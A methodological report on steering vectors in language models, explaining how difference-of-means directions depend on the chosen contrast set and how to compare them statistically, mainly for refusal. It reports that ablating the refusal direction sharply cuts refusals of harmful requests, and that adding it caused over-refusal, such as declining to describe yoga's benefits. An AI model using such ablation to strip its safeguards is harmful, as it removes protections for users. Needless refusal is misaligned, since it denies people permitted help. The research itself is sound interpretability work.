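# Comparing Safety-Relevant Behaviors in Language Models Against Several Contrast Sets

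## What is a foil, and how does it define a direction inside a model?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. One common way to find a behavior inside a language model is to run the model on texts that show the behavior and on texts that do not. The researcher averages the model's internal numbers over each set of texts and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in the space of those numbers. Where the method works, pushing the model's internal state along this direction makes the behavior more likely, and pushing it the other way makes the behavior less likely. Researchers have applied the method to refusal (declining a request), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and many other behaviors.

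The texts that show the behavior form the target set, and the texts they are compared against form the foil, which many papers call the negative or contrast set. The direction comes from subtracting the foil from the target set, so changing the foil usually changes the direction even when the target set stays the same. Some studies therefore compare several directions for one behavior, each computed with a different foil, and the evidence is fullest for refusal.

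### Activations, and why researchers average them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, a few thousand in a mid-sized model, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer revises every list, partly by adding information from earlier tokens and partly by processing each token on its own. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. A prompt of twenty tokens in a model with thirty layers produces six hundred activations, so comparing two prompts requires choosing a layer and a token position.

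An activation is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers suppose that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that the activations for texts with more of some quality lie further along that quality's direction.

The activation for a single prompt reflects everything about that prompt, including its subject, length, phrasing and punctuation. An early technique, Activation Addition, nevertheless used only one pair of prompts, and *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) describes this original form as sensitive to noise in the prompts. Its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many pairs, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts this method as the simpler and well-supported choice. Averaging over a hundred requests on different subjects mostly removes the effect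 of subject and keeps what the requests have in common.

In symbols, let *T* be the target set, *F* the foil, and *h(x)* the activation for text *x* at the chosen layer and position. The difference-of-means direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} h(x)$$

Researchers usually then divide *v* by its own length, which leaves a direction of length one.

### The recipe for refusal

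Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the best-known use of this formula in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their target set held harmful instructions from four public collections of test prompts, and their foil held harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general collection of everyday tasks. They computed the averages from 128 prompts from each set and kept 32 more from each for validation.

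Arditi and colleagues read the activations just after the user's request. Chat software wraps each request in a fixed template, and the last few template tokens come between the request and the model's reply, so they are a natural place to look for a decision about how to reply. The researchers computed one difference of means for every layer at each of these tokens; a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 160 candidates. They then tried each candidate on the validation prompts and kept the one that could best increase and decrease refusal while changing the model's other behavior least.

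Removing the chosen direction sharply lowered refusal rates on a separate test of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers concluded that a single direction mediates refusal in all 13 models. Later work, summarized in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), complicates that conclusion. It reports several independent directions, multi-dimensional "cones", and separate token positions for harmfulness and refusal.

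### Steering and ablation

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. If *r* is the direction, each activation *x* becomes *x* + α*r*, where the number α sets the strength of the push. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that the behavior does not appear if the push is too weak, and the model's performance breaks down if it is too strong. Steering also works on behaviors other than refusal. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a direction for backtracking, which means dropping one line of reasoning and trying another. Adding the direction made their models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

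Ablation removes the direction *r* from each activation *x* by subtracting the activation's component along *r*, so *x* becomes *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*. Everything perpendicular to *r* stays the same. Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behavior, while ablation tests whether the behavior depends on it. Arditi and colleagues interpret their results as showing that their direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ran similar interventions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, but they treat them as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal and do not claim to establish that it causes refusal.

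### "Why this rather than that?"

The word "foil" comes from the philosophy of explanation. Some philosophers hold that "why did this happen?" is usually short for "why did this happen rather than that?", and that the answer depends on the "that", or foil. Khalifa, who shares this view, names Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton as its champions.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. The drought can explain why there is a famine this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries that were just as dry, but the government's failure to store food may. Both explanations can be true of the same famine. On Lipton's account, a good explanation cites a cause that is present in the case at hand and has no counterpart in the foil. The choice of foil also holds fixed every similarity between the two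 cases, including those nobody has noticed.

Subtracting averages does nearly the same thing. It cancels whatever the target set and the foil share to the same degree and leaves whatever differs between them. It also faces a similar difficulty, because two sets of prompts seldom differ in only one respect, just as Lipton concedes that two real cases seldom differ in only one cause.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request. We can ask why it refused this request when it answered an ordinary question. The two cases differ in both what the user wants and how the model responds, and either difference could account for the direction. We can also ask why it refused this request when it answered another harmful one. Both requests are then harmful, so the danger of the subject is roughly the same in each. Arditi and colleagues used the first contrast. They sorted prompts by content, but chat models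 refuse nearly all of the harmful prompts and hardly any of the harmless ones, so their two sets differed in outcome as well. Their validation step favors candidate directions that affect refusal, but all the candidates come from the same pair of sets.

### Four groups of prompts

To keep content and outcome apart, Joad and colleagues sort prompts by both, which gives four groups. The example requests here are invented.

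| Group | Request | Model's response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR | Harmful | Refuses | "How can I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away?" |
| HC | Harmful | Complies | "Write a letter that frightens my aunt into changing her will." |
| BR | Benign | Refuses | "How do I shoot a wedding in poor light?" |
| BC | Benign | Complies | "How long should I boil an egg?" |

The BR row shows over-refusal. The photographer's question is harmless but contains a word that might lead a model to refuse it. A prompt's group depends on the model as well as the prompt, since one model may answer a request that another refuses. Joad and colleagues assign the groups based on how the model behaves before any steering. They call a request "harmful" if a dataset marks it as one to decline, including some requests that are merely too vague to answer.

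Any two groups define a direction. The 2024 refusal recipe is close to HR minus BC, and the question about two harmful requests corresponds to HR minus HC.

A made-up model shows how the choice of foil changes the direction. Suppose its activations hold only two numbers, one that rises with the danger of the subject and one that rises when a refusal is coming. Real models' activations are not so clearly labeled. If the activations average (4, 3) on the HR prompts, (0, 0) on the BC prompts and (4, 0) on the HC prompts, then HR minus BC is (4, 3), a mixture of danger and refusal, and HR minus HC is (0, 3), which is refusal alone.

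Cosine similarity measures how far two such directions agree. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which one computes by multiplying the directions entry by entry, summing, and dividing by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. For the toy model, the sum is 9 and the lengths are 5 and 3, so the cosine similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

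We can now ablate each direction from the average refused prompt, (4, 3). Removing the HR minus HC direction leaves (4, 0), which eliminates the refusal number without changing the danger number. Removing the HR minus BC direction leaves (0, 0), which eliminates both. Someone who watched only the model's replies would see refusal stop in both cases and could not tell which direction was purer. This is a reason to compare the directions themselves as well as their effects.

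### The foils in use

Ordinary prompts are the easiest foil to obtain. Arditi and colleagues used them. Joad and colleagues compared most of their target sets with one shared pool of benign requests, so any difference between two of those directions must come from the target sets. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this choice "random", because the foil can be any collection that lacks the concept.

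They call the main alternative a "contrastive" foil, which expresses the opposite of the concept. In their example, the target set is lower-case strings such as *aab*. A contrastive foil would hold upper-case strings such as *ABB*, while a random foil might mix upper-case strings with Greek ones. The contrastive foil differs from the target set in letter case, and the random foil also differs in alphabet.

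The two sides of a contrast can be matched more closely than this. Wang and colleagues wanted a direction that leads from the word "treasury" to the word "bank", so they gave a model lists of clues for each. Both lists contain "money" and "finance", but one includes "teller" and the other "bonds". They discarded any pair of lists whose lengths differed by more than two tokens, since the direction might otherwise reflect length. They warn that the two sets in such work often also differ in length, syntax, answer format and framing, and that the direction may then reflect those differences instead of the concept. They consider how to construct the contrast a central problem of the field.

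However, using a matched opposite as the foil can produce a direction that suppresses the opposite as well as promoting the target. In a sentiment experiment in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), the target set was positive text and the foil was negative text. Steering with the resulting direction reached a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts but only 0.16 on negative ones, because it also suppressed negative sentiment. To capture sentiment in general, the paper puts both positive and negative text in the target set and uses neutral sentences as the foil.

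Sometimes no matched examples exist. Venhoff and colleagues faced this with backtracking, which occurs in the middle of long chains of reasoning, so they subtracted the average over their whole dataset. That average includes the target examples, but in the plain form of the formula, this only shortens the resulting vector without changing its direction. If the target examples make up a share *p* of the data, then the target mean minus the overall mean equals (1 − *p*) times the difference between the target mean and the mean of the rest. The direction's meaning still depends on what else the dataset contains.

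The last foil in use is the same model before training. The prompts stay fixed, and one subtracts the earlier model's activations from the later model's. The difference should reflect what training added. However, Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Connor Kissane and others which found that base models, which have not yet had instruction training, already refuse to a substantial degree. The subtraction would therefore cancel some of the refusal signal being studied. Training can also rearrange a model's internal space, as Joad and colleagues note in discussing the limits of their own findings, in which case a difference between the two models need not correspond to any behavior.

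None of these is the single correct foil for refusal, just as other years are not the single correct comparison for a famine. Lipton's famine example suggests that using more than one foil can help locate a cause, but two explanations in words are easier to tell apart than two directions, each a list of several thousand numbers. If several very different foils give nearly the same direction, refusal may well be one thing inside the model, though the foils might also share a defect. If the directions diverge, there may be more than one mechanism, or the foils may have differed from the target set in ways unrelated to refusal.

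## How does the direction change when the foil changes, and how should the results be compared?

In the toy model, the same refused requests gave the direction (4, 3) against the foil BC and (0, 3) against the foil HC. These directions differ by (4, 0), and so do the average activations of the two foils, (0, 0) and (4, 0). The match does not depend on the numbers. Let $\bar T$ be the mean activation of the target set, and let $\bar F_1$ and $\bar F_2$ be the means of two foils. Then

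$$v_1 - v_2 = (\bar T - \bar F_1) - (\bar T - \bar F_2) = \bar F_2 - \bar F_1$$

The target set cancels out of the equation, so a researcher could use the two foils alone to calculate how far the direction will move, without any examples of the behavior. The equation applies to directions that have not been scaled to unit length. This equation and the other derivations and worked examples below are original to this report.

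A foil is often a mixture. If a share *p* of its examples comes from the first foil and the rest from the second, the direction is *p*·*v*₁ + (1 − *p*)·*v*₂. In the toy model, a foil that is half BC and half HC gives (2, 3). The mix of examples in the foil therefore determines how much danger the "refusal" direction includes.

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with emotions. Suppose the target set is calm stories and the foil is the average over many other emotions. Most of those emotions are unpleasant, so the direction mostly tracks how pleasant an emotion is, and its meaning shifts whenever the list of emotions changes. Scherbakov and colleagues instead contrast each concept with a named opposite, such as calm with anxious, and they hold that only the pair defines a direction.

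The means of the target set and the two foils form a triangle, and the two directions are the sides that meet at the target. If both sides have length *L* and the foils lie a distance *D* apart, the law of cosines gives a cosine similarity of 1 − *D*²/(2*L*²). Foils that are half as far from each other as from the target therefore give 0.875, whatever the target set contains. Two collections of everyday questions may yield nearly the same refusal direction just because the collections resemble each other, so foils that lie far apart are a harder test of whether the direction stays the same.

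### Two directions that share a set

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d* for *d* dimensions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) puts this standard deviation at 0.014 to 0.018 for the three models it studies. Compared with that baseline, a cosine of 0.5 looks like very strong evidence of a common mechanism.

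A positive cosine between two directions that share a set is not evidence that the groups of texts have anything in common. Take three groups whose average activations are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These groups have nothing in common, since each average is nonzero only where the others are zero. If the first group is the target and the others are the foils, subtracting each foil from the target gives the directions (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2.

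More generally, let *c* be a common center, such as the average of all the activations. Let the target mean be *c* + *t* and the foil means *c* + *a* and *c* + *b*, where the offsets *t*, *a* and *b* are unrelated and hence perpendicular. The center cancels in each subtraction, and every product of two different offsets is zero, which leaves

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{\lVert t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{(\lVert t\rVert^2 + \lVert a\rVert^2)(\lVert t\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2)}}$$

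If the three offsets are equally long, the cosine is 0.5. If they are not, it depends on how distinctive the shared set is.

| Length of the shared set's offset | Length of each other offset | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

The directions between any three groups of texts form a triangle, whose angles sum to 180 degrees. The angles between directions that meet at a corner therefore average 60 degrees, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5.

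This cosine reflects a real overlap, since both directions contain the target set's offset from the center. But that offset includes everything distinctive about the target texts, not just the behavior, so a high cosine confirms only that the target set differs from both foils in some way.

The formula also applies when several target sets share one foil, with the foil's offset replacing *t*. If one group is the target for one direction and the foil for the other, the sign of the result flips, so three unrelated groups give −0.5.

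Centering the activations by subtracting their overall mean is a common repair, but it does not help here. Raw activations tend to share a large constant offset, which makes unrelated averages look alike. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centering reduced the mean cosine between cluster averages in a small language model from 0.36 to 0.002. However, a difference of means already cancels this offset, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* points out. Centering does not remove the shared set's own offset, because the other groups do not have it.

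### What splitting the shared set removes

Two directions that share a sample also share the noise in that sample's average. Suppose someone draws three random samples of equal size from a single pool of prompts and uses one of them as the shared sample for both directions. The true means are identical, so both directions are entirely noise, yet their cosine will be close to 0.5. The formula above applies, with the three samples' errors as the offsets.

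Splitting the shared sample in half solves this problem. The first direction is computed with one half and the second with the other. The errors of the two halves are independent, so the cosine falls to about zero.

The split does not remove a real offset. If the target texts average (1, 0, 0), each half also averages (1, 0, 0), apart from noise. Both directions therefore still contain *t*, and the cosine between them is still 0.5 after accounting for noise.

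*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares directions for different emotions in a speech model, each built from recordings of the same ten speakers. The researchers then rebuilt every direction from one half of the speakers and compared it with directions from the other half. This showed that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from shared speaker identity. A random split of the recordings would have missed this because the same voices would have been in both halves. For prompts, the equivalent is to split by source dataset or by subject.

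### A dominant direction with no mechanism behind it

Researchers who have many directions for one behavior often ask whether a single direction accounts for most of them. They usually check this with the singular value decomposition, which takes the directions as the rows of a table. It finds the line that captures the most of their total squared length, then the best line perpendicular to that, and so on. The share each line captures is often called its share of the variance.

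Suppose there are *K* directions, each with its own target set but all with the same foil, and that all the groups are unrelated with equally long offsets. Every pair of directions has cosine 0.5. The first component then carries

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)/2}{K} = \frac{K+1}{2K}$$

of the variance. For *K* = 11 this is 12/22, or about 55 percent, and each of the ten remaining components carries 4.5 percent. A chart of these shares would show one tall bar and ten short ones, which looks very much like one main mechanism with minor variations. In fact the first component has a cosine of √(11/12), or 0.96, with the foil's offset turned around. It points away from the foil.

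Joad and colleagues present a similar case, in which most of the eleven refusal directions share one benign pool and typical cosines are 0.4 to 0.6. Sharing a pool would raise the cosines, but so would a real mechanism, so the directions' common component is not necessarily an artifact. Suppose the behavior adds a vector *m* to every target set. Each direction that uses the shared pool is then *m* + *t*ₖ − *f*, where *t*ₖ is specific to target set *k* and *f* is the foil's offset. All of these directions contain *m* − *f*, and no analysis of them alone can separate *m* from *f*. Subtracting the average direction removes both.

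Giving each target set its own foil does separate them. With all offsets of length one, the expected cosines are as follows.

| | One shared foil | A separate, unrelated foil for each target |
|---|---|---|
| No common mechanism | 0.50 | 0 |
| Common mechanism *m* | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A cosine of 0.33 between directions computed with separate foils is therefore better evidence of a common mechanism than a cosine of 0.5 between directions computed with the same foil. In practice, separate foils are seldom completely unrelated because they all contain ordinary requests that the model answers, so the baseline will lie somewhere between the two columns.

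### The four groups as a parallelogram

The groups HR, HC, BR and BC allow a comparison that avoids the shared-set problem. Suppose harmful content adds a vector *h* to the average activation and refusing adds a vector *r*. If the average for BC is *c*, then the average for HC is *c* + *h*, for BR is *c* + *r*, and for HR is *c* + *h* + *r*, so the four averages are the corners of a parallelogram.

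HR minus BC, which mixed danger with refusal in the toy model, is a diagonal equal to *h* + *r*. HR minus HC and BR minus BC are opposite sides, both equal to *r*. These two differences share no group, so their cosine would be near zero if the groups were unrelated. But if refusing adds the same vector to harmful and benign prompts, the two directions should coincide.

Few comparisons among the four groups have this property. Four groups yield six directions (ignoring sign) and fifteen pairs of directions, twelve of which share a group. The remaining three pairs are the two refusal sides, the two harm sides (HR minus BR and HC minus BC) and the two diagonals. Comparing the harm sides adds no new information, because their difference is the same vector as the difference between the refusal sides, HR − HC − BR + BC. The length of this vector is worth reporting alongside the cosine, because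 the cosine ignores length and would not show that a refusal signal is twice as strong for harmful prompts as for benign ones.

Four invented cases show the test's possible results. In all four, BC averages (0, 0, 0) and HR averages (4, 3, 0). The three numbers represent, in order, apparent danger, refusal, and a second, separate kind of refusal.

| Case | HC | BR | HR − HC | BR − BC | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
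| Refusal adds one vector to both kinds of prompt | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | 1 |
| Benign prompts trigger a separate kind of refusal | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | 0 |
| Refused benign prompts look dangerous | (4, 0, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | 0.71 |
| Refused prompts of both kinds look more dangerous | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | 1 |

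In the third case, refusal is a single mechanism, but the test suggests otherwise. If requests like the wedding photographer's look dangerous to the model, BR minus BC includes apparent danger as well as refusal. The last case is more troubling because the test succeeds perfectly even though half of the common vector is apparent danger. This could easily happen, since prompts are grouped by how the model responded, and a safety-trained model mostly refuses what looks dangerous to it. Researchers can guard against both errors by choosing prompts that look equally dangerous on both sides of each subtraction.

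*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) applies the same kind of test to the truth of simple statements, using the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. It compares true and false statements in affirmative and negated form. "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" are a true and a false affirmative, and "The Sun is not a planet" and "The Sun is not a star" would be a true and a false negation. If truth added the same vector to every true statement, the difference between true and false statements would be the same for both forms, and the cosine between the two differences would be 1. The measured cosine was −0.415.

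On new affirmative facts, the affirmative direction scored a random true statement above a random false one with probability 0.98. On negated facts, the probability was 0.08, so the direction nearly always scored the false statement higher. A plausible reason is that the true affirmative sentence pairs the Sun with a word that fits it, while the true negated sentence pairs it with a word that does not. A signal for whether words belong together would then enter the two directions with opposite signs.

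The two directions still shared a useful component. Vicidomini added them together, and the sum ranked true negated statements above false ones with probability 0.95. If two directions of length one have cosine *x*, their common part accounts for (1 + *x*)/2 of each one's squared length, or 29 percent here. A failed parallelogram test thus rules out one fixed vector for the behavior, but a direction that works on both kinds of example may still exist. This result comes from one author's work on one model, though it fits earlier work that Vicidomini cites, in which representing truth also took two dimensions.

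### Reliability and the correction for noise

A cosine of 0.8 between two directions could mean that they differ, or that they are identical but were estimated from small samples. Split-half reliability, the cosine between estimates of the same direction from two halves of the data, helps distinguish these cases. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between a false-negative direction and a false-positive direction with each direction's split-half reliability, since even two estimates of one true direction will rarely have a cosine of 1.

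In the speech study, the anger directions estimated from the two halves of the speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65, and the cosine between the anger and surprise directions was 0.60. For happiness, the corresponding figures were 0.60 and 0.59. The method can hardly tell the emotions apart, because each direction is nearly as similar to another emotion's direction as to its own estimate from different speakers.

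Comparing directions can require many more examples than using one for detection. Scherbakov and colleagues measured how many examples a stable direction needs. With 8 stories on each side, the typical direction ranked a random pair of new stories correctly with probability 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions from separate sets of 8 stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

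The number of examples needed for a direction to settle also depends on the concept. Directions needed more examples when the two sides used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization (pursuing a goal other than the intended one) were both among the slowest 5 percent of the 1,036 pairs to settle in all three models. Safety researchers care about such pairs, so a sample size that works for refusal may not work for deception.

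Once the reliabilities are known, one can correct for noise. Suppose the estimate of a direction is the true vector *v* plus an error of squared length *N*. In a space with thousands of dimensions the error is nearly perpendicular to everything else. Two independent estimates then have cosine *r* = ‖*v*‖²/(‖*v*‖² + *N*), which is the reliability. For two different directions with independent errors, the same reasoning gives

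$$\cos_{\text{observed}} = \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \cos_{\text{true}} = \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers, gives the corresponding formula for correlations. For directions, suppose the true cosine is 0.5, each true vector has a squared length of 2, and each error has a squared length of 0.75. The observed cosine is then 1/2.75, or 0.36. Each reliability is 2/2.75, or 0.73, and dividing 0.36 by 0.73 recovers the true cosine of 0.5.

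The reliabilities must be for the same sample size as the observed cosine. Reliability computed between two halves of the data is lower than that of the full estimate, because each half contains less data. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If *r* is the original reliability, the predicted reliability with *k* times as much data is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). *The Illusion of Robustness* uses the formula with *k* = 2.

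The published figures suggest that this formula also works for directions. Scherbakov and colleagues measured cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 with 8 stories. For 128 stories, or sixteen times as much data, the formula predicts 0.91 to 0.93, which matches their measurements. They also report median cosines of 0.988 to 0.990 between directions from 250 stories per side. For 500 per side, the formula predicts 0.994 to 0.995, which also matches the measured range.

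For a refusal example, Joad and colleagues report average agreement of 0.86 between repeated estimates of HR minus HC and 0.77 for BR minus BC. At that sample size, a perfect parallelogram would show a cosine of about 0.81, the square root of the product of those two values. The measured cosine, against a direction from the full training pool, is about 0.28.

The correction assumes independent errors, so one has to split any shared sample before dividing. It is also unstable for unreliable directions, because a small error in a reliability of 0.2 changes the result a lot. A corrected value above 1 usually means that the errors were not independent or that the reliabilities are too low. The correction also cannot remove a difference between the two sets of texts that is unrelated to the behavior, because more data would only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

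Overlapping samples can make the reliabilities too high. Joad and colleagues report agreement of 0.99 between refusal directions from repeated samples of 32 hate-speech prompts, but only 47 such prompts remained after filtering, so any two samples must share at least 17. The direction may well be that stable, but showing this would require disjoint samples.

### What would chance produce?

A measured cosine has to be compared with a null distribution, the range of values that would appear if the hypothesis were false. The easiest null distribution to obtain comes from random directions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/√*d*, or about 0.03. Almost any two directions from real texts will pass this threshold because texts share so many properties, so it mainly excludes unrelated pairs.

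Shuffling the labels is a stricter test. It involves pooling all the texts, then repeatedly assigning them at random to groups of the original sizes and recomputing the cosine. The groups must play the same roles as in the real comparison. If two directions share a target set and all the sets are equally large, the shuffled cosines will center on 0.5. If the shared set is ten times larger than the others, the shuffled cosines will center on about 0.09, because the shared set's average is less noisy.

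Shuffled groups lack the real offsets that cause most of the shared-set effect, so a better null for that effect uses coherent groups unrelated to the behavior. For several refusal directions with a common foil, one could collect groups of harmless questions about cooking, taxes and football, subtract the same foil from each group, and measure the cosines between the resulting directions. If the refusal directions agree no more closely than these do, their agreement is not evidence about refusal.

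When computing the null, the researcher must also repeat every choice made in the original analysis. Vicidomini searched for the layer where truth was easiest to read. When he randomly swapped the labels "true" and "false" within each pair and repeated the whole search 200 times, the best layer scored 0.588 on average, although chance for a single layer is 0.5. His real result was 0.938, well above the null. A researcher who reports the highest or lowest cosine from thirty layers needs to repeat that selection in the null too.

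When two directions share a component that researchers can't remove, they can still test the difference between the directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares the effect of training on insecure code with that of an "educational" counterpart by measuring both conditions against the same reference vectors. The cosines are near 0.02 in both conditions and differ by only 0.00142, about a fourteenth of that. The researchers computed the difference separately for 75 clusters of prompts, then randomly flipped the signs of those differences 10,000 times, and no trial produced an average as large as the one observed. The effect is real but very small, and the researchers could detect it because they paired the conditions.

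### Clusters, rank and subspaces

A table of cosines becomes hard to read with more than a handful of directions, so it helps to cluster them into groups. Joad and colleagues defined the distance between two directions as one minus their cosine, then repeatedly merged the closest ones into larger groups. They chose the number of groups using the silhouette score, which is higher when the members of a group are closer to each other than to the nearest other group. For their refusal directions, the score was highest with two groups. But the silhouette score is undefined for a single group, so this method cannot show that all the directions belong together. To test whether they do, a researcher has to compare the score with scores from a null distribution.

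Rank is the number of independent directions in a collection. Noise alone makes *K* estimated directions span *K* dimensions, so in practice one counts only the components that exceed what a null produces. The choice of foils can also add dimensions. One target set and five foils give five directions, and the difference between any two of them is a difference between foils. Four of the five dimensions therefore contain no information about the target set, so such a collection doesn't show that refusal is five-dimensional.

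The first principal component of the paired differences needs similar care because it follows whatever varies most among them, which may not be the behavior. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the difference of means is the single vector that moves foil activations onto their paired targets with the smallest average squared error. In the paper's multiple-choice test of refusal, steering with the difference of means reached 90 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for the principal component. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), a plot of the activations showed the targets and foils differing along a line nearly perpendicular to the component.

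Vicidomini's data show the same danger in another form. When he mixed affirmative and negated pairs, the leading component had a cosine of 0.96 with the direction that separates the two forms and only 0.16 with the common truth direction. This happens because, for two unit-length directions with a cosine of −0.415, the difference carries 71 percent of the variance and the sum carries 29 percent. The decomposition also ignores signs, so two opposite directions count as one.

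If each behavior or foil yields several directions, one can compare the subspaces they span using a series of angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspaces, and the series ends when the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. A floor and a wall, for instance, have angles of 0 and 90 degrees, because they share one line and are otherwise perpendicular. If the columns of *A* are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of *B* are the same for the other, the singular values of *A*ᵀ*B* are the cosines of these angles.

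A shared foil distorts this comparison even more than it distorts single directions. Suppose two subspaces are each spanned by *k* directions with unrelated target sets, and all 2*k* directions use the same foil. If the offsets are equally long, the largest cosine between the subspaces is *k*/(*k* + 1), and all the others are zero. For *k* = 5 the largest cosine is 0.83, whereas for random five-dimensional subspaces in a model of ordinary size it would be below 0.1. An analyst could easily mistake this one large cosine for evidence of a mechanism that the two behaviors share.

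### Different directions that do the same work

Two directions can behave similarly even when their cosine is low. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write their stories. Directions from one model's stories had a cosine of about 0.87 with directions from the other's, yet they sorted the other model's stories almost perfectly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven styles of training prompt on 36 behaviors. The styles gave distinct directions for the same behavior, but these steered about equally well.

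Each direction is therefore worth testing on the other's data, for example by checking whether BR minus BC separates HR prompts from HC prompts. Vicidomini's reversed result for negated statements came from such a test. The discriminability index *d*′ is a suitable measure. It is the distance between the two groups' average projections onto the direction, divided by the typical spread of projections within a group. Unlike the cosine, *d*′ shows whether the groups overlap.

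The index also helps researchers choose a layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) ranked layers by *d*′ on the training data and steered only at the top three. In multiple-choice tests of five behaviors on three models, this recovered a median of 97 percent of the improvement available from the best of 22 layers. A researcher who uses this method chooses the layer before seeing any cosines, and so cannot choose it for the agreement it shows.

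### A procedure

1. List the sets that each direction uses and mark every pair of directions that shares one. Where possible, give each target set its own foil.
2. Choose the layer and token position by a criterion that does not involve the cosines between directions, such as *d*′ or the effect on steering.
3. Split every set into disjoint halves, by source or subject if the data allow it, and keep matched examples together. Measure each direction's reliability.
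4. Compute the cosines between directions from different halves, and divide by the square root of the product of the reliabilities at that sample size.
5. Compare the results with a null of the same design, including coherent but irrelevant groups. For directions that share a set, expect values around 0.5 without any common mechanism.
6. If all four groups are available, compare HR minus HC with BR minus BC in both angle and length, using prompts that look equally dangerous.
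7. Cluster the directions or count components only after these checks, and run the same analysis on the null groups.
8. Test each direction on the data behind the others, both for separating the groups and for steering.

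## Which comparisons separate refusing from recognizing harm?

HR minus BC mixes refusing with recognizing harm, because chat models mostly refuse what looks harmful. Joad and colleagues tried to separate the two by using harmful prompts that the model complied with (HC) and benign prompts that it refused (BR). In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead compared two tokens of the same prompt, looking for one where the model already represents the harm but not yet a refusal.

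### The four groups in Gemma

In an appendix, Joad and colleagues report their experiment on Gemma-2-9B, an openly available Google model. They read its activations at layer 20, at the template token just before the reply. Their training pool held 11,872 HR prompts and 8,048 BC prompts; they give no sizes for HC and BR. They computed HR minus BC from the whole pool as a reference direction. Then, 100 times, they drew 32 prompts from each side, recomputed the direction and measured its cosine with the reference. The cosine averaged 0.96 and was never below 0.90, so 32 prompts a side are enough to estimate this direction well.

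Two small-sample estimates agree a little less with each other, because both contain noise. The average cosine was 0.92 for HR minus BC, against the 0.86 and 0.77 given earlier for HR minus HC and BR minus BC. On the noise model used earlier, two estimates that agree at *r* should each agree with the noise-free direction at √*r*. The square root of 0.92 is 0.96, as measured, and the square root of 0.86 is 0.93, which is what the researchers found for HR minus HC against its own reference. (A summary table in the paper has 0.92 where the text has 0.96, but 0.96 is the figure that fits.)

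The directions agree much less with one another. The last column is a calculation from the published figures.

| Directions compared | Group in common | Measured cosine | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR − BC and BR − BC | BC | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| HR − BC and HR − HC | HR | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| HR − HC and BR − BC | none | 0.28 | 0.32 |

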